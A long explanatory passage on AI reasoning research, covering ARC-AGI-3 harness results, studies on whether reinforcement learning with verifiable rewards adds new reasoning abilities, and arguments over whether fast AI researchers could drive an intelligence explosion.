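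ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran the model with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. Under the Standard harness, the model has to write notes on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that they fit in the model's context window.

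| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Standard column comes closest to showing the effect of more reasoning alone. The score rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but the model scored higher at no effort than at low effort. The total cost was lowest at maximum effort, perhaps because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves.

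The columns differ mainly in memory. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. On the games it solved under both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. The higher score therefore did not come from more computation. We can learn little about the value of reasoning from the adapter column, because its scores are so close to 100% that they leave no room for a gain.

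OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the test's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's test of Astra is consistent with this result.

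The scores measure efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people needed, so a model that takes extra moves to solve a game loses points. A player who forgets her plan after each turn will waste moves even if she reasons well within each turn.

A third harness, called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human standard had no programs or notepaper.

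A tool can take over much of the work in Lee's room-swap test. In another version of the test, a model only had to read each line and report who had swapped, while an ordinary program kept track of the rooms. All seven models that he tested this way at every length solved all fifteen lists, including the four that had solved none of the longest lists by reasoning alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could already solve the longest lists unaided, but its typical time fell from 136 seconds to about 10. Because every line followed the same pattern, a short program with no language model also solved all fifteen lists.

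## Whether training adds reasoning abilities or better use of old ones

Giving a model more steps or more attempts does not change its weights. Further training does, and it has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. Some researchers think this training gives a model new reasoning abilities. Others think the base model, which has only learned to predict text, already has these abilities, and that training makes it use them more often and at better moments. On the second view, training improves what Jennings calls calibration but adds no modes.

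### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its most common version, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight.
2. A program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
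3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each solution's "advantage".
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the solutions with positive advantages and less likely to write the others.
5. The process starts again with another problem.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model learns only from its own attempts, and only on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and competitive programming.

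If all eight solutions are wrong, each score equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how often a group contains both right and wrong solutions. For a problem the model solves half the time, 99.2% of groups of eight contain both. For one it solves once in a thousand attempts, only 0.8% do. RLVR therefore learns quickly from problems the model sometimes solves and very slowly from those it almost never solves, which is a reason to doubt that it can supply an ability the model lacks.

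### One attempt against many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing trained models with their base models. For mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six problem sets ranged from school exercises (GSM8K) to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard American competition. Each model made 128 or 1,024 attempts at every problem, depending on the set.

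With one attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming tasks and problems with diagrams gave similar results. On AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

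For example, suppose the base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score for one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model will solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues saw something similar happen gradually during training. A 7-billion-weight base model solved 10.2% of a set of test problems with one attempt and 69.1% with 256. After 150 training steps it solved 25.1% and 68.3%, and after 450 steps it solved 28.3% and 63.9%.

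Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

The base model needed about four attempts to match one attempt by the trained model, and about 128 to match 64. The advantage from training therefore shrank from fourfold to twofold as the number of attempts grew, and it disappeared at the bottom of the table. The advantage is larger for anyone who cannot check the answers, and so cannot pick out a correct attempt.

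The base models do not always overtake the trained ones. Yue and colleagues also trained one model with six versions of the algorithm. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, all six trained models solved between one and six more problems than the base model at 256 attempts. The base model had already solved 96.2% of the set, which left little room for improvement.

From these results, Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR models reason in ways "already present" in the base model. In support, they found that a base model gave fairly high probabilities to solutions its trained version had written, although they checked only two problems.

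Calling a solution "already present" in a base model is informative only if we specify how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, so its base version could in principle write any solution. Yue and colleagues accept that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, but they say what matters is that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts.

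On the other hand, a model may never solve a problem only because of the researchers' sampling settings. At each step, the software chose only among the most likely tokens, those that together made up 95% of the probability. If a solution depends on a token outside that group, it has no chance of appearing under these settings, even though the model gives it a small chance.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

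Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. A high score over many attempts may therefore include a lot of luck. Base models make more mistakes, which gives them more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. The base models also caught up in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. The researchers also checked solutions by hand. For each model, they took the GSM8K problems it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and looked for at least one solution with sound reasoning. They found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest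 that remained, the base model had a sound solution to five out of six (they left out a seventh as unclear) and the trained model to four out of six.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) thought these checks covered too few problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they proposed a stricter measure that counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and correct reasoning. Reading every solution by hand would have taken too long, so they had another language model judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts themselves. By this measure, a trained version of a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model outperformed the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

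This result depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge sometimes accepted bad reasoning, the base model would probably benefit more, because more of its reasoning is bad, so such mistakes would not explain the trained model's lead. But the judge might also reject sound reasoning that is badly laid out. Base models often write untidy answers, so this kind of mistake could make the trained model's lead look larger than it is.

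Wen and colleagues also explain how training can improve reasoning even when a program checks only the final answers. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time. Sound solutions earn a reward more often, so on average training makes them more common. They prove this for a simplified version of GRPO with large groups. The proof requires that the group contain both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't apply to problems the model never solves.

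Their theory describes how correct reasoning becomes more frequent in a model that already produces some, so it is compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues believe.

### Habits that base models already have

Several studies have looked for reasoning habits in models before this kind of training. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four: checking a result (verification), abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), dividing a problem into smaller goals, and working backwards from the desired result (backward chaining). Zhang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that base models already have such habits. They also cite *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), which found that models trained to reason mainly learn when to use these habits.

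Zhang and colleagues then measured how much of a trained model's advantage comes from a small number of choices. They ran a base model and its trained version on the same text and, at each step, compared the token each model ranked first to come next. When the two tokens matched, the base model chose the next token as usual, partly by chance. When they differed, the software inserted the trained model's top-ranked token, and the base model continued from there.

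The software inserted the trained model's token at only about 4% of positions. The combination solved 18.4% of the 120 AIME problems on one attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model alone and 19.3% for the trained model. It therefore achieved 90.5% of the gain from training.

The trained model begins almost every solution with the word "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of that word alone. They tried simple rules too, such as making the base model write "Wait" whenever it was about to start a new heading after a formula.

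| Who chose the text | One attempt | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

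Surprisingly, one opening word, "Alright", recovers about a third of the gain. This may be because the base model was trained on many kinds of text, and "Alright" makes it more likely to continue with careful working. If so, that part of the gain needs no new ability, because the base model generated everything after the first word.

The later tokens contributed more, and they are harder to interpret. These solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent meant that the base model received roughly 250 hints in each one. The number of borrowed tokens is a poor measure of how much skill went into choosing them. A club chess player who could ask a grandmaster about two moves in every fifty would play much better, but this wouldn't show that the club player already knew how to play that well.

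The rule about "Wait" made the base model pause at fixed places, which often interrupted reasoning that was going well. It failed badly, even though the trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per solution. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or words that signal second thoughts. So the useful skill was knowing what to write at a particular point, rather than the habit of writing "Wait". This is consistent with Venhoff's conclusion about timing, though Zhang and colleagues tested only a few crude rules, and a more sophisticated one might work.

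With 256 attempts, the mixture also solved more of the problems than the trained model (67.5% compared with 61.4%), though it used more computation because both models had to run at every step. It seems to have kept more of the base model's variety, since it produced about ten different openings in 16 solutions, compared with three for the trained model. Improving performance at one attempt therefore does not have to cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the mixture follows lines of reasoning that the base model could never have found.

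### Five steps at 30% each

A model can be fairly good at every step of a problem and still almost never solve it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that this is how training produces new abilities. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets all five right with probability

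0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024

or about 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the chance of getting all five right rises to 0.7⁵, or about 16.8%. Success on each step has only slightly more than doubled, but success on the whole problem has become about 69 times more likely.

Wang and colleagues call a model incapable of solving a problem if its chance of success is below about 2.3%, because a model that fails 128 times in a row probably has a chance below that. They say that the five-step problem, at 0.24%, would produce no successes in 128 attempts. That is the likelier outcome, but by the formula for repeated attempts, the model would still solve the problem at least once about 27% of the time, and about 91% of the time with 1,000 attempts. Whether the model is "incapable" therefore depends on how many attempts it gets.

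Their standard for success is also generous. They call a problem reliably solvable once the model succeeds in 12.5% of its attempts, because eight attempts will then produce one success on average. But a model at 12.5% still fails seven times out of eight. To solve a five-step problem in more than half of its attempts, a model would have to get each step right more than 87% of the time.

Checking individual steps would raise the success rate even more than extra attempts would. Suppose the model that gets each step right 30% of the time could try each step up to eight times, with a program checking each try. It would get through any one step 94% of the time and through all five about 74% of the time. That takes at most forty steps of work, the same as eight complete attempts at the problem, but at least one of those attempts would succeed only 1.9% of the time. The base model in this example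 fails partly because nothing catches its mistakes until the end.

To test the theory on problems that the models could not have memorised, Wang and colleagues invented four small systems of calculation with unfamiliar notation. In one, based on the Enigma cipher machine, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds two groups of three letters, starting again from A after Z, so ACZ and BBC make BDB. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on problems with one such operation, then tested them on problems with two to five.

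Training on single operations helped with the longer problems. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% passed the 12.5% success threshold after training. The trained models solved those problems in about 60% of attempts on average, a figure that excludes the 77.4% of problems that did not pass. Going from no successes in 128 attempts to a success rate of about 60% is a large improvement, whether or not the model was "incapable" before.

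A model's chance of solving a whole problem also tended to follow the product of its chances on the separate steps, as the theory predicts. But training made Llama and Gemma models lose some single-step skills they had mastered earlier, because it rewards a higher average even if the model gets worse at some problems.

### New combinations of old skills

A model can solve longer problems by getting better at each step, and perhaps also by learning to combine the steps. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, mentioned by Wang and colleagues, that supports the second possibility. It concludes that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has into ones that its base version lacked. Similarly, a person might know how to reverse a word and how to remove its vowels, but still have to learn to do one after the other without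 losing track.

The benchmark *OMEGA* (2025) separately tests three kinds of generalisation that training might improve. Exploratory generalisation means using a known method on harder problems of the same type. Compositional generalisation means combining methods that the model learned separately. Transformative generalisation means dropping the familiar method and finding a different kind of approach. Training Qwen models clearly improved exploratory generalisation, but it improved compositional generalisation only a little and transformative generalisation hardly at all.

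The experiment by Wang and colleagues falls mostly under the first heading, because its longer problems repeat an operation from the same system. Transformative generalisation is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by a new way of thinking, and training improved it least. Even a model that found a different approach might be using the same basic steps in a new arrangement, just as four NAND gates can be arranged to compute XOR.

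### Longer training and a little teaching

The early studies may have stopped too soon. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer and on more subjects, and claimed in the full title of their paper, *ProRL*, that prolonged training "expands reasoning boundaries". Cai and colleagues cite this as one of the more optimistic results. The *ProRL* result conflicts with the experiment by Yue and colleagues in which the 256-attempt score fell as training went on, though that run was fairly short and used only mathematics.

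Cai and colleagues tried a different approach in June 2026. Under RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so they gave models extra help with such problems. They trained five models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in three rounds. In each round, they first had the model try every training problem 256 times to find which ones it could only just solve and which it could not solve at all. Next, they trained it on 20 to 43 worked solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model. Then they ran ordinary RLVR on problems selected to suit the model's current level.

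On three sets of test problems, this training raised the average score at 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Before the training, there were 538 cases in which one of the five models failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. Afterwards, the models succeeded in 226 of those cases but failed in 38 where they had succeeded before, which left 350 failures.

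The teacher's solutions make it hard to credit RLVR with the gain. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can go beyond its base version by learning from a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation. Cai and colleagues used only forty solutions, far fewer than usual, but did not report how the models did with the solutions alone. They think the teaching lets the models solve a few more problems occasionally, and that RLVR then makes those successes regular. This is plausible, since even a small rise in the success rate makes groups with both right and wrong answers much more common.

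Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts before the extra training, even though Wen and colleagues trusted it to judge other models' mathematics. A strict limit on answer length could produce such scores by cutting off solutions. If so, the training may partly have taught the models to finish in time. The scores for one attempt are also uncertain, because some of them differ between two tables. One trained model's MATH500 score is 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in the other.

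### What each study means by "new"

Much of the dispute comes from measuring different things.

| Study | What would count as new |
|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Solving problems that the base model does not solve in 128 to 1,024 attempts |
| Wen and colleagues | Solving more problems with correct reasoning as well as a right answer, in up to 1,024 attempts |
| Wang and colleagues | Going from no success in 128 attempts to success in at least 12.5% of them |
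| Cai and colleagues | Solving, in 256 attempts, problems that the base model failed to solve in 256 |

The table does not include Zhang and colleagues' work because they measured which choices produce the gain but left open whether any of it comes from new reasoning abilities.

By these definitions, two studies can agree on how often a model solves a problem before and after training, yet disagree about whether training gave it a new ability. If the model solves a problem 0.24% of the time before training and 16.8% afterwards, Yue and colleagues, with 1,024 attempts, would probably find that the base model could already solve it, while Wang and colleagues, with 128, would probably find that training had created a new ability.

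Even when the number of attempts is the same, studies disagree about whether ordinary RLVR makes more problems solvable. It did in the invented systems of Wang and colleagues, where the trained models stayed ahead up to 128 attempts, but it usually did not on the mathematics problems of Yue and colleagues. The difference may come from what the base models had seen before. Competition mathematics is common on the internet, so a base model has probably learned most of the methods and can find the right one with enough attempts. Nobody had published exercises in the invented systems, so the models had more left to learn. Even within mathematics, Cai and colleagues found that the effect of ordinary RLVR ranged from a loss of 18 points for one model on one set of problems to a gain of 24 for another.

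Another question is whether base models reach their rare correct answers by reasoning. Yue and colleagues say they usually do, based on people's reading of solutions to a few dozen problems. Wen and colleagues used a model to check many more solutions and say that base models often don't. People could settle this by reading a large random sample of solutions from base and trained models without knowing which model produced each one.

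None of the studies shows a trained model performing a basic operation that its base version could not. Any new abilities come from doing familiar steps more accurately, in better combinations or at better moments. Jennings could accept all of this, but it also shows how little his claim rules out, because a model can go from almost never solving a problem to usually solving it without acquiring a new mode.

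### From small models to large ones

Wen and colleagues say that most research on RLVR has used models with at most 32 billion weights, because the training is expensive. Zhang and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues trained theirs for only 100 steps. The leading systems of 2026 came from much larger training programmes, and outside researchers usually cannot get the base versions needed for a comparison.

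Larger models may gain more from RLVR, because a better base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, which gives the training more correct answers to reward. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights stayed well ahead of their base versions as the number of attempts rose, whereas the lead of a 1.5-billion-weight model shrank. But that study stopped at 16 attempts, and the trained model in Zhang and colleagues' results was also still far ahead at that point.

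Leading systems also learn in ways the small studies left out. Yue and colleagues suspect that RLVR stays close to the base model partly because the model writes a single answer and receives only a score for it. They think training in which a model acts, observes the result and tries again might lead it to solutions its base version would not find. An agent that runs its own programs receives information that its weights did not contain, so the base model's unaided attempts are a poor guide to what such an agent could learn.

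The direct test would give the base version of a leading system hundreds of attempts at problems that only the trained version has solved. This would be expensive for problems like the Erdős conjectures. At $300 an attempt, 1,024 attempts at each of the 68 would cost about $21 million.

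## Whether a fast thinker could give itself new abilities

In the studies of RLVR, people chose the method, the problems and the models. A machine that thought fast enough might do that work itself and design a mind better than its own. *Superintelligence 5* explains Bostrom's distinction between a system's direct reach, which is the tasks it is already good at, and its indirect reach, which also includes what it could do after developing the technology for other forms of superintelligence. Bostrom thinks speed, collective and quality superintelligences differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others.

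A mind that began as a faster copy of ours might therefore end up qualitatively smarter, even though the speed-up itself added nothing. The argument needs three premises:

1. The fast mind can do the research.
2. The research does not have to wait long for slow outside processes.
3. Better designs exist, and finding them does not become too hard.

Vinge's dog could not do the research needed to give itself new abilities, however fast it thought, but an emulation of a good engineer could do whatever research the engineer could. Jennings would say that a new design can only improve a mind's calibration, but better calibration may be enough to meet Bostrom's definition of quality.

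Given unlimited time, people might also build a better mind, so much of the dispute is about how long the fast mind would have to wait.

### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher François Chollet published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* on 27 November 2017. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving a brain alone cannot raise it very far. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve exceptional control over their surroundings.

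Chollet accepted that systems can improve themselves. Better robots can build better robots, for example, and investors with more money can make more money. But he thought improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck, so progress stays roughly linear, as he believed it had in science. He made the same point in the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but said this does not mean it needs a lot. For example, an AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days. He also thinks the range of human ability is a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. He argued that, by Chollet's reasoning, someone who had seen only chimpanzees could conclude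 from the cleverest of them that no human would ever walk on the Moon.

His main example is DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This is good evidence that a machine can sometimes do in days what took a civilisation centuries. But Go has simple, fixed rules, and the program could play every game inside a computer without waiting for the outside world. The example therefore does not show how fast a machine could learn something that requires slow experiments.

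*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2016) reviews research on how people become experts, which partly supports Chollet. Practice improves a skill only when people find out how well they did. Weather forecasters become good at their job because they soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts may never find out, and thinking faster would not give them that feedback.

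Yet the same review describes amateur "superforecasters" who predicted political events more accurately than professional analysts with access to classified data. Their forecasts for 300 days ahead were better than other participants' forecasts for 100 days ahead. Better thinking can therefore produce more accurate predictions from the same information, or even from less.

Chollet also claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In response, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster in a virtual world, where they could use computers but not do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might become only 50 times faster, which would still fit a year's progress into about a week. He therefore accepted that bottlenecks exist but disputed how severe they are.

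### What self-modification can alter

When a system changes itself, some part normally stays the same. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that builds copies of itself from a description, which it does not rewrite while building. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, asks what happens if a system could rewrite every part of itself, including its goals, its picture of itself and even the tests by which it recognises a later version as the same system.

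Perrier represents a change to the system as an operation U, and the way the system tells its parts apart as an operation D. If U and D give the same result in either order, the change has left those distinctions alone. Perrier proves that if the order matters, the change also affects any picture of itself that the system builds from those distinctions, unless several effects happen to cancel out. In the extreme case, nothing may be left that makes it the same system after the change.

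This result concerns identity rather than ability, so it does not count against any of Bostrom's premises. A fast mind could still design a more capable successor. But the result suggests that a mind that rebuilt itself completely might have replaced itself rather than given itself new abilities.

### Research that has to wait

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. Suppose a fraction f of the job runs s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The new time is (1 − f) + f/s of the old time, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

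1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a research project takes 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments, so that f = 0.8. If the researcher thinks ten times faster, the thinking takes 8 days and the project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. If she thinks a thousand times faster, the thinking takes less than two hours and the project takes just over 20 days, which is just under five times faster. Faster thinking can never speed up the project by more than a factor of five, because she still has to wait 20 days for the experiments.

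The law assumes that she keeps doing the same work, but a fast thinker could use extra thought to avoid some of the waiting. At a thousand times normal speed, she could think ten times as much about which experiments to run, and this would take her less than a day. If it let her skip half the experiments, the project would take 10.8 days, a more than ninefold gain.

Yudkowsky's guess depends on this kind of change. For a thousandfold speed-up of researchers to make progress 50 times faster, thinking would have to take up about 98% of the work. He also guessed that computers a thousand times faster would speed up AI research by at most a factor of five. A fivefold gain would require computing to take up about 80% of the work. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't describe the same fixed list of tasks. Both guesses could still be right if researchers changed what they did, and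 Yudkowsky expects his fast researchers to run smaller experiments.

### A company with slow employees

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much an AI company would lose if its employees were slower. They compare three imaginary companies, measuring time and computing power as the employees would experience them. The last row of the table gives the number of chips per researcher.

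| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Typical of a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | All among the world's best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
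| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose researchers are AIs that think 50 times faster than people. It has ten million chips, but each chip would seem 50 times slower to these researchers.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about twenty times. Anyone who expects fast AI researchers to add little therefore has to explain why slowing down human researchers would reduce progress so much.

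One explanation is a shortage of chips. SlowCorp's employees have far more chips than they can use, while AutomatedCorp's have one each. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a farmer who loses most of her crop with a hundredth of her usual water but gains little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that this effect matters much in AI, because the computing power used in research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years without either people or chips becoming an absolute limit.

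A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the number of experiments on models close to the largest size is what matters, and that it has not grown in the same way. Thousands of experiments on models as small as the 2019 model GPT-2 might never have shown anyone how to train a model to reason. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that it would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

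The thought experiment is a good test of whether someone's guesses about waiting are consistent, but it doesn't measure how long AI research has to wait.

### Faster coding and slower releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured a bottleneck of this kind in software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the year before. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

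| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review code and manage releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and human effort is 0.25. At zero, extra code could not make up for a shortage of reviewers at all. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did four-fifths of a job infinitely fast, Amdahl's law would allow a fivefold gain, but the same type of formula with an elasticity of 0.25 would allow only about a 1.7-fold gain.

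Better tools raised the number of releases. Autocomplete alone added 10%, compared with 30% for all three generations of tools together. The researchers also found more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps in the first three months after launch.

This is evidence against the premise that the work doesn't have to wait, at least while people are still involved in it. A fast mind that reviewed its own code would avoid one delay, but it could not make customers try new apps any sooner. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools. Demirer and colleagues checked for this in several ways, but some developers may have adopted a tool just before a busy period.

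AI companies report that AI has had large effects on their own work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent, and that each employee now produces eight times as much code. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

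Both sets of figures are self-reported, and neither measures how fast AI improves. Lines of code are an especially poor guide, since in the GitHub study they rose seventeenfold while releases rose by less than a third. The figures do show that AI can do part of the work, which gives some support to the premise that a machine can do the research.

A test by METR gives weaker support. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, so better methods existed. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500 and mostly spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve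 on a record from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for an improvement of about 4%, but the agents had made only small contributions.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. If the robot only picked ten times faster, it would strip the low branches sooner but could not reach any higher. To get the rest of the apples, it would have to build a ladder. Bostrom expects a fast mind to do the equivalent by giving itself new abilities.

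### Whether improvement can sustain itself

Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same chips, and a more capable model helps its researchers find better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether this loop could keep progress accelerating without more human researchers or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires each gain to speed up the search for the next one by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

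They estimate that a model one point higher on Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared at roughly 9%. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive with 9% gains and about four times with 15% gains. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. The estimate relies partly on how much engineers say AI helps them. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

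Thinking faster does not necessarily make such a loop self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if it is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research can speed up progress without raising the number above 1. If each improvement leads to another 0.8 times as large, for example, the total can never exceed five times the first improvement (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). A laboratory that completed its cycles ten times faster would only approach that limit ten times sooner.

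Bostrom's argument does not require endless growth, however, because a loop that eventually stopped could still produce a qualitatively smarter mind if the total gain was large enough.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic about the loop, but it concerns a future in which AI does all the work of developing AI. It argues that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests that new ideas are not getting harder to find too quickly for progress to accelerate. A fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments, and training a new model could take months. Forethought expects these limits to slow progress but still thinks an acceleration is plausible.

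Finding better designs may take many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. They also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which shows that there was plenty of room for better designs but not how much remains. Some improvements have an obvious limit. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

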